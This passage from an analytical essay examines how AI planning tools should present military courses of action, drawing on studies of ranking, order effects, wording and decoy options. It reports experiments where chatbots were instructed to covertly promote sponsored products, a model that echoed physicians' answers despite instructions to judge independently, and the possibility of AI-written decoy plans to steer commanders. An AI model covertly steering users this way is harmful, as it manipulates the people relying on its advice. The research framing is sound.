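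Miller's main concern is fixation, in which people look for evidence about one answer and neglect the others. A tool that recommends A and explains its choice will describe the strengths of A and the weaknesses of B. A user who suspects that B is better gets little help checking whether it is.

His example of the alternative is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights three of seven possible conditions and sets aside the others as unlikely. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, sees that the lesion's position on the back, its colour, its scarring and its occasional bleeding support that diagnosis. Its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then examine the other two conditions in the same way.

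A planning tool could work similarly for the brigade that has to seize a town. An officer who favours the river road might ask for the evidence and learn that the road is faster but that all the supplies would have to cross one bridge. The officer could then ask about the high ground. But while a lesion has a true diagnosis, the best COA depends partly on what the commander wants. Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI does not help determine the values of the people affected by a decision, so the commander would still have to set the priorities.

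With evaluative AI, the software still influences which options users consider. A tool that cuts seven diagnoses to three selects them by likelihood. Miller suggests that a tool could highlight every option within a certain probability of the most likely one, perhaps without showing the probabilities. Unless the tool disclosed its cut-off, users would not know the rule used to select the shortlist.

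Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, which Miller cites, suggests that an unranked list is not enough. Trainees who fixated on an initial option did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about all the options did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. By analogy, a staff might do well to pick a favourite early and use the wargame to look for evidence against it. A tool that listed five courses of action with no evidence about them would give the staff little help with this.

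Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent medium- and high-stakes decisions, where people are accountable for the outcome and have time to explore. A division planning an attack for the day after tomorrow may meet those conditions, but a commander reading Agent Network's options within seconds of a new report does not. Miller also concedes that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too, and that evaluative AI is unlikely to reduce the mental effort of deciding.

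### Tests of evaluative AI

Researchers have tested evaluative AI and similar designs on house prices, incomes, word puzzles and medical cases, with conflicting results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) report the most favourable results in *Towards the New XAI*. They asked 302 members of the public to judge whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. Some participants saw the AI's prediction and the evidence behind it, while others saw evidence for and against each price level but no prediction.

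People who saw the evidence on all three levels gave more accurate probabilities than people who saw the AI's prediction, and took no longer. Their average Brier score, a measure of squared forecast error where 0 is perfect, was 0.27, compared with 0.29 for those who saw the prediction. They matched the AI's wrong answers less often (53% of the time, compared with 74%), but they also departed from its correct answers more often (24%, compared with 18%).

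The balance between these two effects depends on how often the tool is right. Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them, which favours any design that makes people less reliant on it. If people made mistakes at the same rates with a better tool, those who saw its prediction would make fewer mistakes overall once it was right more than about three-quarters of the time. The evidence could also mislead people. For one house, it pointed strongly to a medium price and all the participants chose medium, but the price was high.

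Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit. In this experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.23 with evaluative AI, 0.20 with no AI and 0.17 with only a recommendation, but the differences were not statistically significant. Participants with evaluative AI took about 52 seconds per case, against 41 for those who saw only a recommendation. They had to click to see the evidence, and only 57 of the 91 did so in every round. Le and colleagues displayed evidence from the start, which may help explain the different results.

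AI recommendations can change the kind of mistakes people make without changing their overall accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, while others could explore the evidence but received no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations accepted that a theme was present on less evidence. People who only explored the evidence kept about the same standard as those with no AI, though they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people given only a recommendation.

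If officers reacted in the same way, they might accept a COA on thinner evidence because the software had proposed it. Whether this does harm depends on whether a staff risks more by accepting a flawed plan too readily, which may lose a battalion, or by demanding too much proof, which may lose the battle. In Benk and Miller's experiment, the people without AI were very cautious and tended to miss themes that were present, so lowering their standard of evidence brought it closer to neutral.

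Medical staff working under time pressure are a closer comparison to a headquarters. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 emergency-care providers from six hospital systems decided which life-saving treatments simulated trauma patients needed, with 30 seconds to answer after each case description. Compared with having no AI, they made significantly better decisions with a display that included recommendations, but not with one that only organised the patient's information. The two displays did not differ significantly from each other. Neither was full evaluative AI, because the providers could not ask for evidence about a treatment they had in mind. One physician interviewed during the design work found a "medium" risk rating hard to use without knowing "is it recommended, or is it not?" *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*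 (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which physicians did no better with several options to consider than with one recommendation.

Experts may still want to check a machine's output against their own judgement. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2025) describes an 18-month study of the development of a Norwegian hospital tool that predicts cerebral palsy from videos of infants. Technical explanations of the model did not satisfy the clinicians, but they came to trust it once a simple graph let them compare its predictions with their own assessments. The study involved nine infants and three clinicians, and did not test whether the clinicians made better decisions. Because the tool also gave a risk score, the case supports Miller's emphasis on evidence more than the idea of withholding the machine's answer.

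The ranking of courses of action depends on priorities that only the commander can set. This is a stronger argument for unranked options than these experiments, which do not establish that people decide more accurately without a recommendation.

### Can a staff hide behind an unranked list?

An unranked list might also let a staff avoid committing to a recommendation. Officers who send the commander five options without stating a preference cannot be wrong about which is best, and they leave the commander to do the work that Lerch wanted subordinates to do.

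Doctrine requires the staff to give the commander a recommendation even when its software provides an unranked list, though practice may differ.

A staff that has not formed its own recommendation can hide this more easily when the software ranks the options than when it only lists them. If the staff presents the software's first choice at the decision briefing, the commander may not be able to tell whether the officers argued over it or copied it. A staff that arrives with five options and no preference has obviously left out the recommendation, and the commander can send the officers back to finish the work.

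Lack of time is a more serious problem, because an unranked tool relies on officers to compare the options themselves. Most of the divisions that Harrell describes already skip the wargame, and a staff with no time to compare five COAs may pass them all to the commander or take the one at the top of the screen. When time is short, the commander may do better to limit the number of COAs at the outset, as the Army's manual allows, than to ask the software for a longer list.

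## Designs that delay the ranking or make it depend on the commander's priorities

A third view holds that the choice between ranking and not ranking is too simple. Most objections to a machine's ranking concern one feature of it, such as a total score that hides the commander's priorities, the removal of options without anyone's approval, or a top-ranked option that officers see before they have studied the problem. Designers can change that feature and keep the rest of the software's analysis. Some designs change what the ranking contains, and others change when the staff sees it.

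### Scores without a total

The simplest design leaves the total scores off the decision matrix. After the software screens and simulates the courses of action (COAs), the staff gets a table with a row for each criterion the commander approved and a column for each COA. The cells can hold plain measurements, such as hours to reach the town, vehicles lost or days of fuel left. Each staff section checks the row it knows best and corrects it after the wargame. The staff then compares the COAs row by row, as the Army advises, and shows the commander the corrected table alongside its recommendation at the decision briefing.

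If the software shows no total, it no longer sets how many lost vehicles an hour is worth. But officers can easily add up the scores themselves, and a hurried planner may just count the rows that each COA wins. Counting gives every criterion equal weight, which the commander may not want. In the Army's sample matrix, COA 2 wins three rows to two however much the commander cares about the town. Measurements in different units are harder to add up than scores out of ten, though colouring the cells green, amber and red makes them easy to count again. A table can also count nearly the same thing twice, for example if it has one row for vehicles lost and another for combat power remaining.

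Some people also dislike getting several answers that seem about equally good. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, one physician called it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Only six of the 158 physicians who left comments described this kind of confusion or discomfort.

### Rankings that depend on stated weights

The software can instead calculate the totals and report which weights put each COA in front. Suppose it scores two COAs from 0 to 10 on a fixed scale. COA 1 gets 8 for holding ground and 4 for preserving the force, while COA 2 gets 5 and 9. If holding ground carries a weight of w and preserving the force carries the rest, the totals are:

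COA 1 = 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w

COA 2 = 5w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 4w

The totals are equal when w is 0.625, so COA 1 leads if holding ground carries more than about 63% of the weight, and COA 2 leads otherwise. The staff would see this result during COA comparison, after the wargame has corrected the scores. At the decision briefing, they could show the commander that the choice depends on how much holding the ground matters. This helps when commanders discover their priorities only on seeing the plans.

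*A Robust Decision Making Framework for Optimal Strategy Selection in Warfare* (2022) presents a mathematical model of combat in which the best strategy depends on how the commander weights three goals: gaining an advantage in strength over the enemy, keeping friendly strength above a minimum, and holding part of the force out of the fight. The way a ranking depends on the weights can be short enough to state in one sentence. In a civilian example from *Using simulation to incorporate dynamic criteria into multiple criteria decision-making* (2020), one option comes first unless the weight on cost exceeds the combined weights on local jobs, customer satisfaction and two measures of queueing.

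Such a statement is only as reliable as the scores it is based on. If COA 1 should have scored 7 for holding ground, the crossover would move from 63% to 71%. The civilian example tests this sensitivity by varying the scores at random by up to 10%, ten thousand times, to see whether the leading option stays first.

More criteria make the result harder to express. The software could report that COA 2 leads under 80% of all possible weightings, but a busy reader may take that as an 80% chance that COA 2 is the best plan. The 80% is a share of all possible priorities, most of which the commander doesn't hold. The design also makes manipulation easier, because an officer who knows the weight at which the ranking changes can argue for one that makes a favourite win. Showing the original weights beside any new ones would let the commander see what had changed.

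### Removing COAs that another COA matches or beats

A tool can shorten a long list of COAs without weighting the criteria. It removes a COA only if another one is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. In this invented example, higher scores are better.

| Criterion | COA A | COA B | COA C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Protection of the force | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Civil control | 6 | 4 | 7 |

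COA A ties with COA B on protection and beats it on speed and civil control. No set of weights can put B ahead of A, so the software removes B. It keeps A and C because A is faster and C is better on the other two criteria. Before the wargame, the staff sees A and C in no order of preference, with a note that A outperformed B.

This answers the objection that a shortlist includes priorities the commander never approved. It also removes some of the poor plans that can change the order of better ones when a staff adds up ranks. *Sensitivity Assessment of Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methods in Chemical Engineering Optimization Applications* (2024) discusses this fault, known as rank reversal, for methods that engineers use. A staff that works with ranks should therefore remove such plans before ranking the others.

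The rule may not shorten the list enough. If 300 COAs had unrelated scores on two criteria, about six would remain on average. With five criteria, about 84 would remain, which is far too many to wargame, so the software would need another rule, such as grouping similar plans.

The rule can also remove a good plan. A one-point gap in speed may be smaller than the simulation's margin of error. COA B may also have a strength that no criterion covers, such as deceiving the enemy, or be the best fallback if the enemy blocks A's route. A cautious design would remove a COA only when the gaps were larger than the likely error, and would let officers restore it.

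### A ranking that the staff sees second

An AI planning tool can also rank all the COAs but withhold the ranking while the officers wargame and compare them. The software displays its ranking only after the officers have recorded which COA they prefer and why. The staff then discusses any difference before the chief of staff decides what to recommend.

These designs are meant to keep the staff from anchoring on the software's top-ranked option. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a team at an Army War College wargame in July 2025 that asked a system running GPT-4o for a plan. The plan looked sound but didn't account for resource limits. The players noticed the flaw after thirty minutes, yet one of them still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to think about a problem before they consult AI. They call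 their evidence anecdotal, and newer models have long since surpassed GPT-4o.

The clearest experimental support comes from teaching. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to three groups and analysed results from 218 of them. Each trainee chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios. One group answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, one saw the recommendation first, and one had no AI. When the recommendation was misleading, the group that answered first got 53.5% of the final answers right, compared with 37.3% for the group that saw the recommendation first. When it was sound, the two groups got 65.2% and 66.2% right, a difference that was not statistically significant.

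Half of the recommendations were misleading, far more than a staff should tolerate. If people performed at the same rates with a tool that was right 80% of the time, answering before seeing its recommendation would raise accuracy by only about 2.4 percentage points. The advantage would disappear once the tool was right about 94% of the time.

Physicians did no better overall when they gave their opinion before seeing the AI's. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 physicians work through up to six diagnostic cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% without AI. Cases took 631 seconds with the AI first and 688 with the physicians first. Neither difference between the two orders was statistically significant. But physicians who saw the AI's opinion first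 scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts closest to a staff recommendation, and that difference was significant. The AI alone scored slightly higher than either group, which may explain why seeing its answer early did little harm.

Everett and colleagues also found that the model copied the physicians, even though they had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, its analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, but only 3% when it had not. A planning tool must therefore finish its ranking before anyone enters the staff's choice. Otherwise it may appear to confirm a recommendation it has merely repeated.

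In one variant, the software shows its answer only when it differs from the user's. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, had 86 people judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. Accuracy with this variant was 93.2%, not significantly different from accuracy when the AI's answer was shown at once. People changed their answer in 43.6% of the disagreements. In about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, they had made the same mistake and so received no warning. A military staff could take the lack of a warning as approval of a plan that both they and the software had misjudged.

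A staff that records its choice before seeing the AI's ranking may still change it afterwards. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had already made their own estimates moved about halfway towards the AI's, and further under time pressure. This can be sensible when two independent estimates are equally good, but a staff cannot average two COAs, so it has to keep its recommendation or switch. Dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* also answered before seeing the AI's advice. Their accuracy then rose by 3% when the advice was correct and fell by 7% when it was incorrect.

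A staff could therefore change its recorded choice to match the software's and present the result as its own judgement. A record of both choices, with a written reason for the change, would show the commander that the staff had switched, but officers can write a plausible reason for almost any switch. They could also record a token choice first and wait for the software's answer.

One alternative is to have someone else settle the disagreement. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses a method in which a person and an AI judge a case separately and a second person decides if they differ. If each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the method's accuracy is:

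(0.7 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.826

That is better than either working alone. A chief of staff could fill this role without knowing which choice came from the software. But the formula applies to questions with a right answer, and the best course of action depends partly on the commander's priorities. Officers and software that rely on the same manuals may also make the same mistakes.

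Staff habits could also undermine the delay. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people scoring sleep recordings counted more accurately when they used AI to check finished work, but they tended to prefer having it from the start. At the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, students used a language model mostly during mission analysis and less in later steps. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, recommend requiring planners to bring in the AI's output at set checkpoints, including one at COA comparison. A division that skips its wargame would reach that checkpoint with little analysis of its own to compare.

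### The tool as critic

Critiquing software reviews the staff's plan instead of proposing one. The staff compares the COAs, chooses one and enters it with the reasons. The software then lists missing facts, doubtful assumptions and likely enemy responses, and the officers revise the plan or change their choice before the decision briefing. The idea is older than language models. *Introducing expert critiquing systems* (2009) describes software that reviews a course of action after the user has proposed it. In an early test reported in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues found that medical technologists misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases with a critiquing system than without one.

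This design addresses the worry that software will take over the staff's recommendation, and it pushes officers to look for evidence against the course of action they prefer. It also suits existing doctrine. The U.S. Army War College's *Maximize Your Returns* notes that the Army already directs planners to include red-team functions, which challenge a plan's assumptions and look for its blind spots. People often challenge plans badly when they have to argue a case they don't believe, according to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), and software might do it more consistently.

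An Army brigade tried something similar in a training exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Three of its officers, writing for the Modern War Institute, report that the staff built its courses of action by hand and the executive officer used AI to draft hard questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. The officers thought the questions made the staff more rigorous, but they had no comparison group. Elsewhere in the planning, their AI tools invented names for control measures and got travel times wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. Similar errors in AI-drafted questions could lead a staff to abandon a sound plan.

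Software can also expose an assumption when its estimate differs from the staff's. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes a wargame in which three friendly companies had to pin down more than five enemy ones. The AI estimated that the friendly force would keep 75% of its combat power, which the staff thought too optimistic. The officers then realised that they had assumed weak air and artillery support, while the AI had assumed full support. When they reran the turn with weak support, the estimate fell to 55%. The rerun showed that the estimate depended on the level of support, but not that either figure was right. The staff also found that detailed descriptions of friendly actions biased the AI's results towards the friendly side, so an AI used to critique plans may rate a plan too favourably if it is described at length.

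The best recent experiment found fewer copied errors but no gain in accuracy. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026), 402 people judged whether house prices were low, medium or high. In the critic group, participants gave an answer and the facts behind it, such as living area and overall condition. The software tested how its confidence in that answer would change if it added another fact, such as the number of bedrooms. Participants estimated this change before seeing the software's figure, and could then revise their answer. They never saw the AI's own prediction.

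When the AI was wrong, people using the critic gave the same answer 54% of the time, compared with 67% for people who saw its recommendation. But they also missed 28% of its correct answers, compared with 20%. The AI was right in 80% of the tasks, so per 100 tasks the critic group missed about six more correct answers and matched two or three fewer wrong ones. The critic group's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of any other group, including people with no AI. Tian and colleagues also found that participants using the critic rated the mental demand higher, at 3.9 out of 5, against 3.3 for those who saw a recommendation. The critic made only some participants less likely to copy the AI's errors, but these included people who knew the housing market better, which is mildly encouraging for military use because officers know their subject.

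Criticism alone may leave users wanting an answer. When Sivaraman and colleagues showed physicians only which treatments to avoid, 23 participants wrote that they would prefer to see what to do. A tool that only criticizes can also help a staff improve a poor COA without revealing that another is much better. Tian and colleagues' software addressed this by presenting the strongest case for an alternative answer, which comes close to recommending it. Even without that feature, a staff could submit each COA and recommend the one that received the fewest criticisms.

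## Whether staffs infer a ranking from order, length and wording

A staff can count a tool's criticisms of each option to infer a ranking that the software never stated. It can also infer one from order, length and wording, because people usually put their best idea first, describe it in the most detail and qualify it least. Officers who expect the same of a language model will see a favourite in an unranked list.

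Staff who infer a ranking may be right, because a model asked for three courses of action (COAs) may well draft the strongest one first. But the order and level of detail may also be accidental, and the staff has no way to tell. Supporters of an open ranking can argue that officers can at least challenge a score they can see.

If the order, length and wording of COA descriptions have only a small effect on readers, a designer can list the COAs unranked and stay close to neutral. If the effect is large, an unranked list works like a ranked one that gives no reasons.

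### The cues in a short list

A presentation cue is anything in how an option appears that may suggest a preference. Suppose that a planner asks for three ways to seize the town, in no order of preference, and the software replies:

> COA 1 (main approach): Two battalions attack up the river road behind a rolling artillery barrage while a third guards the western flank. The road is the fastest route, and the brigade should reach the town within six hours. Engineers follow the lead battalion to keep the bridge open, which gives the brigade a dependable supply line for the fight in the town.
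>
> COA 2 (alternative approach): Two battalions attack across the high ground to the north. This could work, although movement may be slow and resupply might prove difficult.
>
> COA 3 (split attack): One battalion attacks on each route. This option is more ambitious and carries significant coordination risks.
>
> All three COAs meet the screening criteria. The choice depends on the commander's priorities, especially the importance of speed.

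Nothing here recommends the river road, yet few readers would come away thinking that the software favoured anything else.

| Cue | In this list | A more even version |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The river road comes first | A random order |
| Length | 59 words for COA 1, 23 for COA 2 and 17 for COA 3 | The same limit for each COA |
| Detail | Only COA 1 has a timing, a flank guard and engineers | The same facts about each COA |
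| Adjectives | "Dependable" for COA 1, "ambitious" for COA 3 | Measurements such as days of supply |
| Caveats | None for COA 1, although all its supplies must cross one bridge | The main weakness of each COA |
| Labels | "Main" and "alternative" | Neutral names |
| Closing summary | Mentions only speed, where COA 1 is strongest | All the approved criteria, or no summary |

Every statement in the list could be true and the list would still be slanted, because the model included details about one COA that it left out about the others. The slant may not reflect any comparison of the plans. A model with a detailed map of the road and a poor map of the hills would also write more about the road.

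Even if the software doesn't volunteer a recommendation, a planner can still type "which would you choose?" under the list or paste the three COAs into another chatbot. The staff then has a recommendation without scores to support it. The answer may also depend on the order in which the model read the options. Columbia Business School's *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT Wants to Be First, New Research Reveals* reports that chatbots chose the first option 63% of the time, while *Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports that Claude mostly favoured the second of two. If the tool refuses to answer, officers may turn to a less suitable one, so it might be better for the tool to answer and save the question and reply with the COAs.

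### The order of the list

Some of the best evidence on order comes from the email that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, sends every Monday to share its new working papers with more than 23,000 subscribers. Until September 2015 the email listed the papers by serial number, which depended on when NBER staff finished checking each one. Nobody judged the papers' quality when setting the order, and no author had ever asked the employee who compiled the list for a better place.

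*It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) compared papers that the NBER announced in the same week. Being listed first brought a paper about 33% more views, 29% more downloads and 27% more citations. Second place gave no significant advantage. Last place brought extra views and downloads, but no significant gain in citations.

Readers who knew the subject were only slightly less affected by list order. First place raised views by about 28% among subscribers with academic email addresses, compared with 34% for all readers in the same analysis. The advantage was greater in lists of more than 20 papers and smaller in July and August, when academics may be less busy. Feenberg and colleagues think that many readers skim a few prominent places on the list because they are short of time or interrupted. Staff officers are often short of time and interrupted too.

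But subscribers could open as many papers as they liked, or none, from a list that averaged 20. A staff has to choose one COA from about three, usually after more than a glance. As a rough guide to what the NBER figure might mean for a staff, if being listed first made a COA 33% more likely to be chosen than each of two equally good rivals, it would be chosen about 40% of the time instead of 33%.

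Short lists can produce the effect too. In *Order in Choice*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues had people sample two to five options one at a time and then choose the best. The first option had a large advantage, though sophisticated participants also tended to favour late options in the longer sequences. The set-up resembles a decision briefing, where the commander hears each COA in turn before choosing. Coglode's *We better remember the first and last items in a list* summarises an experiment by Ert and Fleischer (2016), who showed 468 people the same ten hotels in ten different orders. More people chose the hotels at the start and end of the list.

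Experiments with search engines test how people choose when they have good reason to trust the order. For *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008) had 30 science students in Dublin look up answers to 16 computing questions on what they believed was Google. The software showed some result lists in Google's order and others in reverse. Reversing the order cut the share of first clicks for Google's top result from 70% to 10% and raised the share for its tenth result from 2% to 41%. A separate group of 14 students, who ranked the results after seeing them in random order, largely agreed with Google, so people who read the whole list could see the differences in quality.

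Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues had found much the same with American college students in *In Google we trust* (2007). But when Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated that experiment in April 2016 for *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, their 25 students in Germany were harder to mislead. When the results were reversed, about half of them still clicked on the best result first, compared with about 80% when it was at the top. They also viewed the reversed page for longer, 38 seconds instead of 17. Where they looked depended more on position than on relevance, but relevance had more effect on what they clicked.

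Many of these students were taking courses in library and information management, which may have made them unusually careful searchers. They also rated the relevance of each result after finishing the search, so a result they had already used may have seemed more relevant than it was. Even so, the experiment suggests that readers can overcome a bad order if they spend the time. But Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, found that people searched longer and still succeeded less often when the result they needed was low on the page.

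Researchers disagree about why order matters. Readers may trust whoever arranged the list, or they may stop at the first result that looks good enough. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) points out that earlier studies linking rank to clicks had not directly tested whether trust was the cause. Keane and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, partly because the bias also appears when people see the results as a plain text list, without a search engine's familiar look.

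The two explanations call for different designs. A note that the order is random should help if officers assume that the first COA is the best, but it will do nothing if they lose concentration before they reach the third. The NBER results fit the second explanation better because the order there did not reflect any judgement of quality, although some subscribers may have thought it did.

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 have tested the effect of position in AI-written material, and most of the effects are small. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), regular e-book readers chose a book with help from a chatbot that displayed its suggestions in a row. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When the chatbot put sponsored books first but described them neutrally, people chose one 26.8%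 of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. When an ordinary search page also moved sponsored books up the list, people chose one 22.4% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance or from the chatbot result.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on disputed health issues. An AI summary at the top shifted attitudes slightly more than one in the middle, but its position made no significant difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Position accounted for about 0.4% of the variation in attitudes, compared with about 5% for whether there was a summary at all. In a human comparison group in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), product order shifted choices by four percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

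Order had more influence when it determined which source people read first. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 Americans about a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants read Amazon's AI summary of the customer reviews either before or after a selection of the reviews. The summary had more influence when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either place. Participants consistently rated the reviews more helpful, even though the summary sometimes affected their judgement more. An overview paragraph at the top of a planning tool's output might therefore sway a staff more than the order of the COAs beneath it, and officers might not notice.

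### Length and confident wording

A longer explanation can make a model's answer more convincing. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people answers from three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded.

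People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The median long explanation from GPT-3.5 had 115 words and the median short one had 34. The extra words did not help people judge whether the model was right. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference too small to favour either. People were also much more confident in an answer when its explanation began "I am sure" than when it began "I am not sure".

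The participants judged one answer at a time and mostly lacked expert knowledge of the questions, whereas a staff compares COAs side by side and has expertise in the subject. Comparing them side by side could make length more influential, because officers can see directly that the river road gets 59 words and the split attack gets 17.

In a study by Salvi and colleagues, a chatbot's wording affected which books people chose far more than the order it listed them in. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one, more than twice the share who did when it only listed them first. The chatbot wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on the others, and it added caveats to the others much more often.

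These caveats were the strongest predictor of a person choosing a sponsored book, followed by flat, brief descriptions of the competing books. The chatbot praised nearly all the sponsored books, so the experiment could not show how much the praise contributed. The researchers did not control which tactics the chatbot used in each conversation, so the caveats may not have caused the choices. Still, the result suggests that a staff checking a list for slant should look at what the model wrote about the options it seems not to favour. Only 22% of the people the chatbot tried to persuade reported noticing any bias.

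A planning tool would not normally have instructions to promote one COA, so 61% overstates the risk from ordinary drafting. Without such instructions, the chatbots described sponsored and unsponsored books in much the same way. That is only mildly reassuring, because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random and nothing else set them apart. A model that has simulated three COAs and found one clearly better may not describe them as evenly.

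Slanted wording can also arise without anyone asking for it. UC San Diego's *How much does chatbot bias influence users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, against 52% for those who read the originals. The researchers chose summaries that drastically changed the tone of the review, such as from negative to positive, so the result doesn't measure how often summaries are slanted. ProMarket reports another experiment in which people who relied on conversational AI for shopping advice tended to spend more without getting better products.

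None of these experiments tested military staffs, which could be less or more susceptible to these cues. A staff has few options, criteria that the commander has approved, and specialists who each check part of every plan. If it completes the wargame, it will know far more about the COAs than the software's description contains. But many divisions skip the wargame, and the description may then be most of the information the staff has. The cues should also matter most when the COAs are close in quality, which is when the staff most needs to compare them fairly.

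A staff college could test the question by giving officers the same three COAs in different orders and at different lengths, then comparing their choices. If listing a COA first raised its chance of being chosen from 33% to 40%, the researchers would need about 400 choices for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. There are too few whole staffs for that, so individual officers would be more practical subjects. An effect as large as the one from slanted book descriptions would be detectable in a few dozen choices.

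### How the set itself steers the choice

A list can favour one course of action (COA) even when every description is accurate and equally long, because people judge options partly by comparing them with the others listed. Suppose COA A scores 8 out of 10 for speed and 5 for protecting the force, while COA C scores 4 and 9. To choose between them, the staff must decide how much speed matters relative to protecting the force.

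Now the software adds COA B, with 7 for speed and 5 for protection. COA A is faster than B and protects the force equally well, so nobody should choose B. COA C is slower than B, so it is not clearly better. Adding B makes A look better, and some people who would have chosen C now choose A. Consumer researchers call this the decoy effect. Dumbalska and colleagues found it in an online game where people picked the best deal from three rental properties, each shown with a photograph and a rent. COAs differ in many more ways than those listings did, which may make a decoy harder to recognise or may weaken its effect.

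The decoy effect is separate from the fault in rank-based decision matrices, where adding a poor plan changes the other plans' scores. With a decoy, the scores of A and C stay the same and only the reader's view of them changes. An officer who has to defend a choice at the decision briefing may find a decoy especially convenient, since "A is faster than B at no extra risk" sounds like a reason to choose A, even though it doesn't compare A with C.

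People also tend to prefer the middle option in a set, which researchers call the compromise effect. If a tool offers attacks with one, two and three battalions, the two-battalion attack looks moderate. If it offers two, three and four, the three-battalion attack looks moderate instead, although the enemy and the mission are the same. A planner who asks for a low-risk, a medium-risk and a high-risk COA therefore gives the middle one an advantage before the tool generates any of them, and labeling it "balanced" could add to that advantage.

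Human staffs use the term "throwaway COA", which the Army strategist Chersicla (2023) defines in *A Lesson from History* as one that a planner presents on the assumption that the boss will not choose it. Some planners include one to make the COA they prefer look better and steer the commander towards it. Others think they already know what the commander wants, or have no time to develop real alternatives. Brender described the same habit.

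A throwaway COA is a decoy in the strict sense if it is worse than the favourite in every respect. Two extreme COAs on either side of the favourite instead make it more attractive as the middle option, which is the compromise effect. A COA that is hopeless in all respects may do neither, but it still takes a place that a serious competitor could have had.

The trick can also backfire. Chersicla's example is Nicias, an Athenian leader who opposed the invasion of Sicily in 415 BC. After failing to talk the assembly out of it, Nicias said the expedition would need an enormous force, hoping the cost would put people off. The Athenians became more enthusiastic, because such a large force seemed to make the venture safe. They sent Nicias as one of the commanders, and he died in Sicily. Chersicla concludes that planners should never present a COA they are unwilling to carry out.

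An AI planning tool can produce throwaways without anyone intending it. If a planner asks for three COAs and the model has material for only one good plan, it will still supply three. The second and third may be thin variations or obvious failures, which make the first look better, as a planner's deliberate throwaways would. Drafting each COA in a separate session, from a different starting idea, might give the alternatives a fairer chance.

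A planner who does want to steer the commander can have the software write the weak alternatives. This saves most of the time planners once spent writing plausible bad plans by hand, which could have gone into a good one. Salvi and colleagues also told chatbots to promote the sponsored books without letting people notice. With that instruction, the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%, still twice the 20% expected by chance, and the measure of how well people identified the promoted books fell from 17.9% to 9.5%. A commander reading a polished options paper might be no better at noticing which option is being promoted.

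### What shuffling and fixed formats can repair

The NBER responded to the research on its emails by randomising the order of the papers in each announcement. VoxEU's column on the research, *Order effects reading and citing academic papers*, recommends random order as a simple solution for such lists. Over hundreds of weekly lists, random order gives no type of paper a lasting advantage.

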